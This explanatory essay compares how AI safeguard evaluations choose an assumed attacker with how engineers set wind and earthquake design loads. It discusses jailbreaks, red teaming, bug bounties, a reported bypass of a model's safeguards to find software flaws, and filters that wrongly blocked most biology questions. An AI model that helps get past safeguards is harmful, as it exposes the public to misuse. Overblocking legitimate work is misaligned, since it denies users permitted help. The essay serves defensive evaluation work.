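# Choosing how strong an adversary AI security evaluations should assume

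## What an AI security test assumes about attackers

An AI security evaluation tests whether the defences around an AI model, which developers call safeguards, hold against people trying to get past them. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, banning accounts, and securing the network against people who would steal the model. Developers run these evaluations before and after they release a model, and governments and independent groups run their own. Testers must first choose an assumed adversary, the attacker they design the test around. A filter that stops a teenager with a free account may not stop a state intelligence service, so a report that the safeguards held means little unless the reader knows which attacker the testers assumed. The field has no settled rule for how strong that attacker should be.

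### Misuse and theft

Most safeguards deal with misuse through normal access. For example, a person signs up like any other customer and asks the model for help breaking into a hospital's computers or growing a pathogen. If the model refuses, the person may look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most requests in a domain of harm, such as biological weapons. Developers worry most about these because the person who finds one can use it to ask many questions and can share it with others.

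*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of defence a careful developer might use. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return under another name. The developer also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, buys others on black markets once an amateur could afford them, and updates the defences every 24 hours using the jailbreaks it has collected.

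The other danger is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters and bans. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, explains that when developers publish weights openly, users can remove the refusal training with cheap, basic techniques and switch off any added monitoring, and the developer can no longer patch anything. A thief would be in the same position. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) adds that someone with full access to the weights can generally break a model's safeguards with a few rounds of further training.

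Testers mostly handle theft separately. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step guide for developers, explicitly excludes it. Tests of a company's own network come closer to covering it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in using OpenAI's models to attack the company's systems.

### How testers attack safeguards

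In the cheapest method, a program automatically sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, often wrapped in known jailbreaking techniques, and reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of requests for which the attack worked. A recent example is Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index that combines how well a model refuses harmful requests under common attack techniques with how readily it answers harmless questions. Fixed lists make models easy to compare, but they become outdated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 testing tools and found that the ready-made ones are built around a fixed idea of the attacker and cannot include new methods unless a developer keeps updating them. Over half of the tools used another AI system to judge whether an attack had worked, and none of their documentation discussed how reliable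 those judgments were.

Expert red teams, people who attack a system on behalf of its defenders, can change their approach when an attack fails. They often report their results as the working time an attack took. AISI's team found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, but the effort varied widely. In a comparison of two systems released six months apart, the expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took over 7 hours and required a new attack. A test that checked only whether a universal jailbreak existed would have failed both systems.

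Companies also invite strangers to look for flaws. Under a bug bounty, anyone who reports a flaw can claim a reward. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes reports of jailbreaks through the bounty platform HackerOne, and OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a public contest with $300,000 in prizes run by the security company Gray Swan. The organiser of a bounty or contest sets the prize and the rules but controls only indirectly who attacks, because people decide for themselves whether the money is worth the effort.

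### Capability, effort and frequency

CSET compares the designer of a test to a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who would talk a clerk into opening the door. A team with the wrong tools may fail, and the bank will conclude that it is safe. In tests of AI models, three settings describe the attacker.

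An attacker's capability covers what they know and what they can access. It includes both skill at jailbreaking and knowledge of the harmful subject, and an attacker may have one without the other, as with a virologist who is bad at tricking chatbots. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores the two separately for this reason. Access matters because someone who can retrain a model has options that an ordinary customer lacks. Knowledge of the defence matters too, because an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted for a particular safeguard, can succeed where a standard list of tricks fails.

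The attack budget is the limit a test sets on the attacker's effort, measured in hours, queries, computing power or money. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic budget for attacks on a live service has to be limited, because the operator can ban accounts and fix vulnerabilities while the attacker is still probing.

Frequency is how many such attackers try in a year. It is the easiest setting to forget because a red team exercise includes only the attackers the organiser hired. Descriptions of attackers tend to focus on capability instead. For example, Anthropic assesses whether a model could help "someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon.

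A hypothetical example shows how much each setting matters. Suppose a developer's filter stops 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 1% for 10 attempts and about 63% for 1,000. The developer requires the chance of anyone getting through in a year to stay below 5%.

| Setting changed | Attackers per year | Attempts each | Chance that one attempt works | Chance that someone gets through | Result |
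|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Pass |
| Capability | 1 | 10 | 1 in 50 | 18% | Fail |
| Effort | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Fail |
| Frequency | 100 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Fail |

The filter is the same in every row. Effort and frequency give the same figure because the formula counts only total attempts, though in practice they need different remedies. An account ban may stop one person who tries 1,000 times, but it does much less against 100 people who each try ten times and look like ordinary customers.

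An attack success rate is also hard to interpret unless the tester states what they counted and how many attempts they allowed. An attack that works on one attempt in a hundred scores 1% if the tester counts attempts, but over 99% if the tester counts requests and allows 500 attempts at each.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. Someone who sends the same message 1,000 times with trivial changes will probably get the same verdict each time, which makes the formula's estimate too high. The estimate is too low when attackers learn from each refusal, or when one person publishes a universal jailbreak that others can copy.

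Clymer and colleagues put all three settings into a single estimate of yearly harm:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*. An "attempt" is a whole campaign in which a novice, with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The model represents frequency with *a*, effort with *f* and capability with *p*. Safeguards lower *p* by making everything take longer. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 questions and would ask three a day, which takes 20 days on an unprotected model. If getting round the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker's chance of success on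 day 50 is what it would have been on day 20 without them, and many attackers will have given up by then.

In their model, Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, each independent of the rest. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can adjust every one of them to be more cautious.

### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

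A safeguard test differs from a capability test, which measures what a model could do for someone if no safeguards blocked them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says capability tests aim to measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest simulated network. That capability result does not show how hard it would be for a criminal with an ordinary account to get either model to do the same work.

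The division is unusually easy to see in Anthropic's releases, because the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 bases its assessment of dangerous capabilities on tests of Mythos, but its statement that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak is about Fable.

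Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between general capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The amount of work the developer had put into defences seemed to matter more.

### What depends on the choice

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues advise evaluators to start from the decision the result will inform. When an evaluation tests safeguards, the options are usually to release the model, restrict it to vetted users, or strengthen the safeguards first. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer withhold any model whose estimated risk exceeds a set limit, keep testing after release, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimate rises towards that limit.

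The first weeks of Claude Fable 5 show how people can judge the same bypass differently when they have not agreed on what attacker to assume. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. The Schneier on Security post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) counted the restriction as bypassed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the bypass as minor, since much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and notes that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. Both descriptions fit the facts,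 but the first applies the standard that nobody gets anything past the filter, while the second requires only that nobody gains a dangerous ability they lacked.

Assuming too weak an adversary leads a developer to release a model whose safeguards fail against real attackers. How much harm follows depends partly on how quickly attackers can cause it. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. That delay leaves the developer time to react, but there would be no such delay for harms that an attacker can complete in a few days.

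Assuming too strong an adversary also has drawbacks, which fall mostly on harmless users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but biologists were affected far more. At launch, the filters diverted almost all biology questions to an older model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026). A rewrite in August cut those diversions by about 85% but still left the model unusable for professional drug development. The filter that Anthropic built after the Amazon report stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags routine coding more often. Gekker and colleagues warn that people may eventually stop trusting an evaluation that is too strict, and then ignore it when a real danger appears.

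There are four proposed ways to decide how strong an attacker to assume. One is to ask how often a stronger attacker would appear, much as structural engineers choose which storm to design for by its return period, the average time between storms at least that severe. Another is to name the actors that the safeguards must stop. A third, more demanding approach is to assume the strongest attack that a given kind of access allows. The last is to hold every developer to the same minimum, as the research group FAR.AI proposed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) after finding that two of the four leading models it tested could be broken for under $300 each. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether anyone can estimate the frequency of attacks, what changes once attackers respond to the defence, and how the effort an attack takes in a test relates to the effort it takes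 in practice.

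## How structural engineers choose a design load

Structural engineers also have to decide what their buildings must withstand. A storm stronger than any on record is always possible, and nobody could afford a house that would survive every storm. Building codes therefore set a design load, the force a structure must be able to carry, such as the pressure of wind at a certain speed. Most American codes take their loads from ASCE 7, a standard the American Society of Civil Engineers revises every five or six years. The current edition is ASCE 7-22, and the 2027 editions of the model building codes refer to it, according to Goupil (2026), in *September 2026 Message from Managing Director Jennifer Goupil*.

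### The condition for failure

A beam fails when the load on it exceeds what it can carry. If *S* is the load and *R* the resistance, failure means that *R* < *S*. Engineers know neither number exactly, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody can forecast the worst wind of the next 50 years. They treat both as random, which gives

P(failure) = P(*R* < *S*) = ∫ *F*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f*(*x*) describes how likely the largest load in the building's life is to be *x*, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that the beam is too weak to carry *x*. The integral adds up the chance of failure over every possible load. Failure can mean exceeding any limit that engineers have specified, even one on how much a floor sags, but the rules for loads mostly concern parts that break or buckle.

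Suppose that beams of a certain type can carry 190 units on average, with a standard deviation of 18, and that the largest load in 50 years averages 100, with a standard deviation of 24. The safety margin *R* − *S* (strength minus load) then averages 90. If load and strength are independent, its standard deviation is √(18² + 24²) = 30. A beam fails if the margin drops below zero, which is three standard deviations below its average. If load and strength are also normally distributed, the chance of that is about 0.13%.

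Engineers usually know resistance better than load, because they can test beams in a laboratory until the beams break. Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues collected such results in the National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980), the study behind modern American load rules. For a common type of steel beam, they estimated an average strength 7% above the handbook value, with a standard deviation of 13% of the average. The standard deviation was 37% of the average for the largest wind load in 50 years, and over 100% for earthquakes.

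### From a weather record to a 700-year wind

The wind speeds in ASCE 7 come from more than 500 weather stations, each with at least 15 years of records, according to Zhou and Fong (2026), in *Lost in Load Factors*. No station has measured winds for 700 years, so engineers have to extrapolate. One method is to take the strongest gust of each year and fit an extreme-value distribution, a curve suited to maxima rather than to ordinary days. A common choice for wind is the Gumbel distribution:

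*G*(*x*) = exp(−exp(−(*x* − *m*)/*k*))

*G*(*x*) is the chance that a year's strongest gust stays below *x*. From the data, engineers estimate *m*, which sets the typical yearly maximum, and *k*, which sets how much the maxima vary. To find the gust speed with a 1-in-*T* chance of being exceeded in any year, they solve *G*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*T*. When *T* is large, the answer is close to *m* + *k* ln *T*.

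The return period, *T*, is safer to think of as a yearly probability than as a waiting time. A 700-year wind has about a 0.14% chance of occurring in any given year, even if one occurred the year before.

Because the speed grows with the logarithm of *T*, much rarer winds are only moderately stronger. Zhou and Fong give a formula that researchers fitted to long records from places without hurricanes:

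*V*(*T*) / *V*(50) = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12*T*)

This formula gives a 700-year wind 26% faster than the 50-year wind. Force rises with the square of speed, so the load is about 60% greater. Each tenfold increase in the return period adds the same amount to the wind speed, 23% of the 50-year speed. Designing for rare storms would cost far more if each tenfold increase doubled the force instead.

That slow growth depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Yearly maxima also waste information, since a year with four great storms contributes only one number. NIST's *Extreme Wind Speeds* describes the alternative of using every peak over a high threshold. Analysts usually fit these peaks with a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* is

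P(*X* > *x*) = ζ [1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

where *u* is the threshold, ζ the chance of passing it, and σ the spread of the peaks above it. The shape parameter ξ matters most for rare events. If it is negative, wind speed has an upper limit. At zero the tail dies away exponentially, as in the Gumbel case, and if it is positive the tail dies away much more slowly, so that extreme winds are far more severe. For winds other than hurricanes, ASCE 7-22 assumes that ξ is zero, according to Hintermaier and Lin (2024), in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds*. In their own hurricane study they ruled out positive values, which may overestimate speeds at long return periods. Judgement therefore enters even here, where the records are good.

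Hurricanes hit any one place too rarely for this kind of fitting, so the makers of the ASCE 7 maps simulated them. They sampled each storm's starting point, heading and central pressure from historical records, moved the storm along a plausible track, and calculated the wind at places along the way.

The uncertainty grows as engineers extrapolate to rarer winds. ASCE's *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods* puts the standard error for non-hurricane winds at roughly 7 to 9 mph for the 700-year speed, 9 to 11 mph for the 3,000-year speed and 13 to 16 mph for the 100,000-year speed.

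### Return periods over a building's life

An owner cares less about this year than about the whole time the building will stand. The formula used earlier for repeated attempts against a filter applies here too, with years in place of attempts. If a wind has a 1/*T* chance of occurring in any year, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent years is one minus the chance of never seeing it:

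1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*

A 50-year load has a 64% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, so a building designed to survive only the 50-year wind would probably face a stronger one in that time. The chance falls to 39% for a 100-year load and about 7% for a 700-year load.

ASCE 7 sorts structures into four risk categories and assigns each a return period. The wind speeds in the table are for New York City and come from the *Basic design wind speed* section of its code.

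| Risk category | Examples | Return period | Chance of a stronger wind in 50 years | Design speed in New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Barns, storage sheds | 300 years | 15% | 110 mph |
| II | Homes, most businesses | 700 years | 7% | 117 mph |
| III | Schools | 1,700 years | 3% | 127 mph |
| IV | Hospitals | 3,000 years | 1.7% | 132 mph |

Engineers design a hospital to withstand a rarer storm than a barn on the neighbouring plot, though both face the same weather, because the hospital's failure would do more harm. It is full of people who cannot easily leave, and the town will need it most just after the storm. The extra protection is also fairly cheap to build. In New York, designing for the 3,000-year wind instead of the 300-year wind raises the wind speed by 20% and the force by 44%, but cuts the yearly chance of a stronger wind by a factor of ten.

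People with more to lose can choose longer return periods. ASCE notes that certain liquefied natural gas facilities must withstand 10,000-year winds. The insurer FM Global, which pays for damaged roofs, sets roof loads that Zhou and Fong equate to a return period of about 8,800 years. Shorter exposure can justify a shorter return period. A half-finished building that stands for five years has the same 7% chance of experiencing a 70-year wind in that time as a finished building has of experiencing a 700-year wind in 50 years, though the guidelines for construction sites add a margin.

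Most buildings are stronger than their design load requires, so a 7% chance of exceeding the design wind means less than a 7% chance of collapse. Engineers need to know both the return period and the margin used with it to judge how safe a building is. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* gives the example of an older rule under which engineers multiplied the 50-year wind load by 1.6. The result was about the same as the 700-year load with no multiplier.

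### The reliability index

To compare the safety of different designs, engineers use the reliability index β. In the simplest case it is the average safety margin divided by the margin's standard deviation, so the beam described earlier has β = 90/30 = 3. If load and strength are normally distributed, then

P(failure) = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than β standard deviations below its average. An index of 1.75 corresponds to a failure probability of about 4%, 2.5 to about 0.6%, and 3 to about 0.13%. Each extra unit cuts the probability very roughly tenfold, according to *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, an early account of the method in a steel industry journal.

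Ellingwood and colleagues called these probabilities "notional", meaning that an engineer can use them to rank designs but should not expect failures to occur at those rates. The true distributions are seldom known, particularly in their tails, where failures happen. The calculation also covers only one part of a building. The National Academies put the yearly chance that a beam with an index of 3 reaches its limit at around 1 in 100,000. They put the chance that a well-designed frame collapses at about a tenth of that, because neighbouring parts can take over the load.

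### Load and resistance factors

Few designers ever calculate β. They check an inequality instead:

φ*R* ≥ Σγ·*Q*

*R* is now the strength given by the standard formulas, and each *Q* is the effect of one kind of load, such as the building's own weight, its occupants or the wind. The resistance factor φ, which is below one, allows for weaker material than expected. Each load factor γ is usually above one and allows for a heavier load than expected. A committee works out the probabilities once, when it chooses the factors, so designers need only do arithmetic.

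Applying a separate safety factor to each load solves a problem with the older practice of keeping stress below a fixed fraction of a material's strength. For example, a wall's own weight might compress it by 400 pounds per square inch while the design wind pulls on it with 500. The net pull is 100, so a wall that can take 200 seems to have a safety factor of two. But a wind load only 20% greater pulls with 600 and brings the wall to its limit. Engineers have blamed this mistake for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England. Under the 1980 proposals, a designer would count only 0.9 of the helpful weight and 1.3 times the wind, which gives a net pull of 290, more than the wall can take.

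The size of a factor reflects how uncertain the load is. For a floor, Ellingwood and colleagues recommended multiplying the building's weight by 1.2 and the load from occupants by 1.6, because designers can calculate weight from drawings but can only guess at future crowds and furniture. Their best estimate for weight was nearer 1.1, but they chose 1.2 because they doubted the profession would accept anything lower.

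They also had to account for loads that act together. A building's heaviest occupancy and strongest wind will almost never coincide, so designing for both peaks at once would waste material. The team assumed that one load reaches its lifetime peak while the others stay at ordinary levels. Their wind check therefore combined 1.3 times the wind load with half the nominal load from occupants. The current standard uses a wind factor of 1.0 because its wind maps already use long return periods.

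### Calibration to existing practice

To decide how high β should be, the team calculated the index for steel, concrete, timber and masonry parts that met the codes of the time, and used the results as a guide. They did not derive it from the value of a life or a survey of what the public would tolerate. The values ran from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls, but many common designs fell between 2.5 and 3. The team set targets of 3 for weight, occupants and snow, 2.5 when wind was involved and 1.75 when earthquakes were. They then searched for the load factors that came closest to these targets across common combinations of loads, giving more weight to the combinations they thought most frequent.

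The main argument for this calibration is that existing buildings had rarely failed over a long period, and engineers broadly agreed that ordinary designs were satisfactory. Matching the average of past practice preserved that record while removing inconsistencies between designs. It also meant the committee did not have to state an acceptable number of deaths, which might have been impossible to agree on. The National Academies concede that no one knows exactly what failure rate society would accept for buildings.

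However, calibration cannot show that past practice was right. Failures would be rare whether the level of safety was sensible or wasteful, and nobody had decided that some masonry walls should be so much safer than steel ties. The gap between the targets for wind and gravity loads is harder to defend. Taken literally, the targets allow a failure probability more than four times as high when wind is involved. Ellingwood and colleagues suspected that part of the gap was an artefact of their model, which left out the help that cladding and neighbouring members give in resisting wind. They kept the lower target because buildings did not seem to be failing, and left the matter to the profession.

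The argument lasted for decades, and McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018) still described it as unresolved in *Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals*. They recalculated the reliabilities using newer research on wind direction, which matters because the strongest wind may not hit a building from its weakest side. They found that, with the return periods now in ASCE 7, reliability against wind was comparable to reliability against gravity loads where hurricanes do not dominate.

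### Designing for a chance of collapse

Earthquake engineers have gone further and set a target risk, which limits the chance of collapse itself. Their earlier maps showed the shaking that had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of about 2,500 years. Designing for that shaking did not make buildings equally safe everywhere, because buildings do not all collapse just above the mapped level. Some collapse in weaker shaking and others survive much stronger shaking, depending on the quality of construction and the details of the ground's movement.

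Engineers describe this variation with a fragility curve, which gives the probability of collapse at each strength of shaking. They combine it with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking exceeds each strength. An invented example shows why they need both. Towns A and B have the same yearly chance, 1 in 2,500, of shaking above the design level, but moderate shaking is three times as common in Town B.

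| Shaking | Chance of collapse if it occurs | Yearly chance in Town A | Yearly chance in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, below the design level | 2% | 20 in 10,000 | 60 in 10,000 |
| Strong, above the design level | 15% | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Extreme | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Chance of collapse in 50 years** | | **0.7%** | **1.1%** |

Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, found the same pattern in real data. They used continuous curves and the formula

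P(collapse in a year) = ∫ P(*A* > *c*) *f*(*c*) d*c*

where *A* is the strongest shaking of the year and *f*(*c*) describes how likely the building's collapse point is to be *c*. From computer simulations of buildings designed to the code, they estimated a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking. They compared a site in the San Francisco Bay Area with one near Memphis. The mapped shaking was similar, at 1.38 and 1.29 times the acceleration of gravity, but the chance of collapse in 50 years was 1.1% at the Bay Area site and 0.7% near Memphis. Across the country, the chance varied by almost a factor of four.

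To make the risk equal, they adjusted the design shaking, which shifts the fragility curve, and repeated the calculation until the chance of collapse reached 1% in 50 years. The Bay Area value rose slightly to 1.44, while the Memphis value fell to 1.04. The result depended little on the assumed spread in collapse points, but more on the 10% estimate. The 1% target was again a calibration, roughly matching the average for buildings designed to the existing maps in the western United States.

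The method has been in ASCE 7 since the 2010 edition and remains the basis of American earthquake design, according to *Development of liquefaction-targeted design basis in U.S. seismic provisions* (2026). The country does not meet the target everywhere. Near a known active fault, engineers cap the design shaking at what they expect from a typical large earthquake on that fault. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) reports that these caps leave buildings at higher risk, mainly in coastal California, and describes two proposals for phasing them out. The method also uses a generic fragility curve. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warns that this curve may make buildings look too safe where the geology differs greatly from the conditions behind it.

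Even buildings that meet the earthquake target have a higher chance of failure than is accepted for other loads. A 1% chance in 50 years is about 1 in 5,000 per year. For other loads, the National Academies cite accepted yearly probabilities from about 1 in 33,000, for failures with mild consequences, down to about 1 in 1.4 million, for sudden and widespread failures.

### What the method assumes

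Engineers can choose loads this way because they assume that the load does not adapt to the design, that usable records exist, that the hazard is roughly stable, and that the failure condition is known.

A building's shape affects how hard the wind pushes on it, but designers can calculate that effect. The building's strength doesn't affect how strong storms are, how often they arrive or where they go. Engineers can therefore estimate the load before they settle the design, and treat *R* and *S* as independent. Explosions and deliberate damage need separate treatment, since an attacker can pick the weakest building.

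Engineers can estimate a 700-year storm from records that don't contain one, but only if the records include enough storms of the same kind. Hintermaier and Lin cite earlier research showing that analysts who group hurricanes with other winds underestimate the extremes. Calibration requires a record of buildings as well as weather. The 1980 team could adopt existing practice as a standard only because many buildings had stood for decades under loads that engineers understood.

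The lifetime formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that the years are independent. The hazard may vary a little around its average, but past maxima become a poor guide if the average itself changes, as it is likely to for hurricane winds in a warming climate.

Finally, someone has to define failure in advance and identify how it could happen. For ordinary buildings, committees have already listed the ways a beam, column or wall can fail, and laboratories have tested most of them. The designer of an unusual structure may also have to list the ways it can fail, and the calculated probability of failure excludes any that the list omits.

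## Setting the attacker by how often a stronger one would appear

An AI developer could choose its assumed adversary much as engineers choose a design storm. It would decide how often it could accept a serious breach, estimate how often attackers of each strength would try, and improve its safeguards until it expected breaches no more often than that accepted rate. No developer or government appears to have adopted such a standard.

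Writers on AI have borrowed pieces of the engineering method. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, compares the reliability targets of ASCE 7-22 with the risk of human extinction from AI, but borrows only the target and specifies no load or attacker. The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares testing AI with testing metal rods to be used up to a stated weight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, come closer to the full method. They suggest that AI safety frameworks either define the worst credible events a system must survive, as nuclear engineers do with the largest plausible tsunami, or describe how likely events of each size are. The design-load method needs the second of these, a distribution of how likely attackers of each strength are.

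### Why set a target risk

Most leading developers rely on capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that such thresholds often leave out who is likely to attack, and that safeguards not tied to a concrete harm are hard to justify or calibrate. They contrast this with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can use such limits to work out which tests a component must pass.

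Some AI companies describe the attackers they mean to stop but are vague about the chance of stopping them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a security level, defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a system can "likely thwart" most attacks by someone with several weeks and up to $10,000. If "likely" means 60%, four in ten of these attackers get in, compared with one in a hundred if it means 99%. A developer with a target risk would have to state the probability it means.

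A target also lets developers match the strength of a test to the harm a failure would cause. Engineers design a hospital to withstand rarer winds than a barn, and a developer could likewise accept one breach every five years that helps someone commit petty fraud, but only one every 10,000 years that helps someone start a pandemic. Under the stricter target, the developer would have to consider rarer and stronger attackers. Lesser harms would still need their own targets because, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn, minor risks may become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale.

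The method scores every safeguard in the same unit, breaches per year, so a developer can compare an identity check with a better filter. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's measured failure probability by the number of queries it will receive, and concludes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. For example, a model that fails once in 10,000 queries and one that fails once in 100,000 would probably both get a perfect score on a 500-question test. Over ten million queries, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 100.

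Numbers also make mistaken forecasts easier to identify. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly damage stays the same, reviewers know to look for the mistake.

### From storms to attackers

The developer starts by choosing a harm and defining a breach. Suppose a breach means someone gets enough help from the model to shut down a hospital's computers. With a looser definition, the same test yields more breaches. The stress-testing study, for instance, reports results under three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts other non-refusals and gibberish.

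The next step is to choose a target risk, and precedents from other fields vary widely. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) puts the highest yearly risk that well-run refineries routinely accept from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the choice as social and political, depending on who bears the risk and who benefits. AI developers cannot avoid this choice by calibrating to past practice, as the 1980 building committee did, because they have no comparable record.

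The developer then estimates λ, the number of attempts per year, for each level of attacker, counting a whole campaign as one attempt. AISI used a convenient set of levels when it tested how far 14 language models would help with fraud: people without technical skills, technically skilled individuals, and organised groups.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives one of the few published estimates of this kind. It divides potential lone attackers by education and estimates how many people in each group have the necessary skill, what share would try in a year and what share the authorities would stop. It puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15%, a return period of about 670 years. The chance rises to 1%, a return period of 100 years, if future AI systems give substantial help and nobody adds safeguards. The 90% range for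 the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, or once in 670 years to once in eight. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but it is disputed whether anyone can estimate such frequencies well enough to use them.

A developer that knows how often attackers at each level try could choose which attacker to assume by return period, the average time between attempts, as engineers choose a wind speed from a map. If organised groups try once every five years on average, a developer that wants to be ready for the 20-year attacker must assume a stronger one. This works for wind because a building that survives a 700-year storm will almost certainly survive a 50-year one. But a filter that usually stops experts may still have a gap that an amateur finds by chance, so the developer also needs to know how often weaker attackers get through.

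Red teaming supplies that information as a fragility curve, which gives the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds at each level of attacker. Both ends of the curve are hard to measure. Organised attackers are expensive to imitate, so a developer can afford only a few trials. If three of ten hired teams get through, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 7% to 65%. Imitating amateurs costs little, but they seldom succeed, so testers would need about 6,000 independent attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that their chance of success is below 1 in 2,000.

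Extreme-value statistics, which engineers use for storms, may reduce some of that work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts with the probability that a model answers each test query harmfully. If a fraction *G* of queries have a probability at or below some threshold, the chance that the worst of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *G*^*n*, the same formula as for repeated attempts against a filter. The researchers used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The formula treats queries as random draws, so it would suit careless or casual users better than someone searching for the worst query.

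Finally, the developer multiplies each class's attempts by its chance of success and adds the results:

breaches per year = Σ λ*p*

The sum has the same form as the earthquake calculation for Towns A and B. If the total exceeds the target, the developer strengthens the safeguards, measures *p* again and repeats the calculation.

One way to strengthen defenses is to add layers. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), an attempt gets through *n* layers with probability *q*^*n* if each layer fails with probability *q*. Three layers that each fail 8% of the time let through about 1 attempt in 2,000, and a fourth would cut that to about 1 in 24,000. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, but Bloomfield and Rushby caution that engineers cannot take this for granted. For example, a message that fools the model may also fool the classifier checking it.

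### An example with three classes of attacker

Suppose a developer has done all this for the hospital attack and wants no more than 0.05 breaches a year, or one every 20 years. All the figures are invented.

| Attackers | Attempts per year (λ) | Chance that each succeeds (*p*) | Breaches per year (λ*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| Skilled | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Organised | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
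| **Total** | | | **0.26** |

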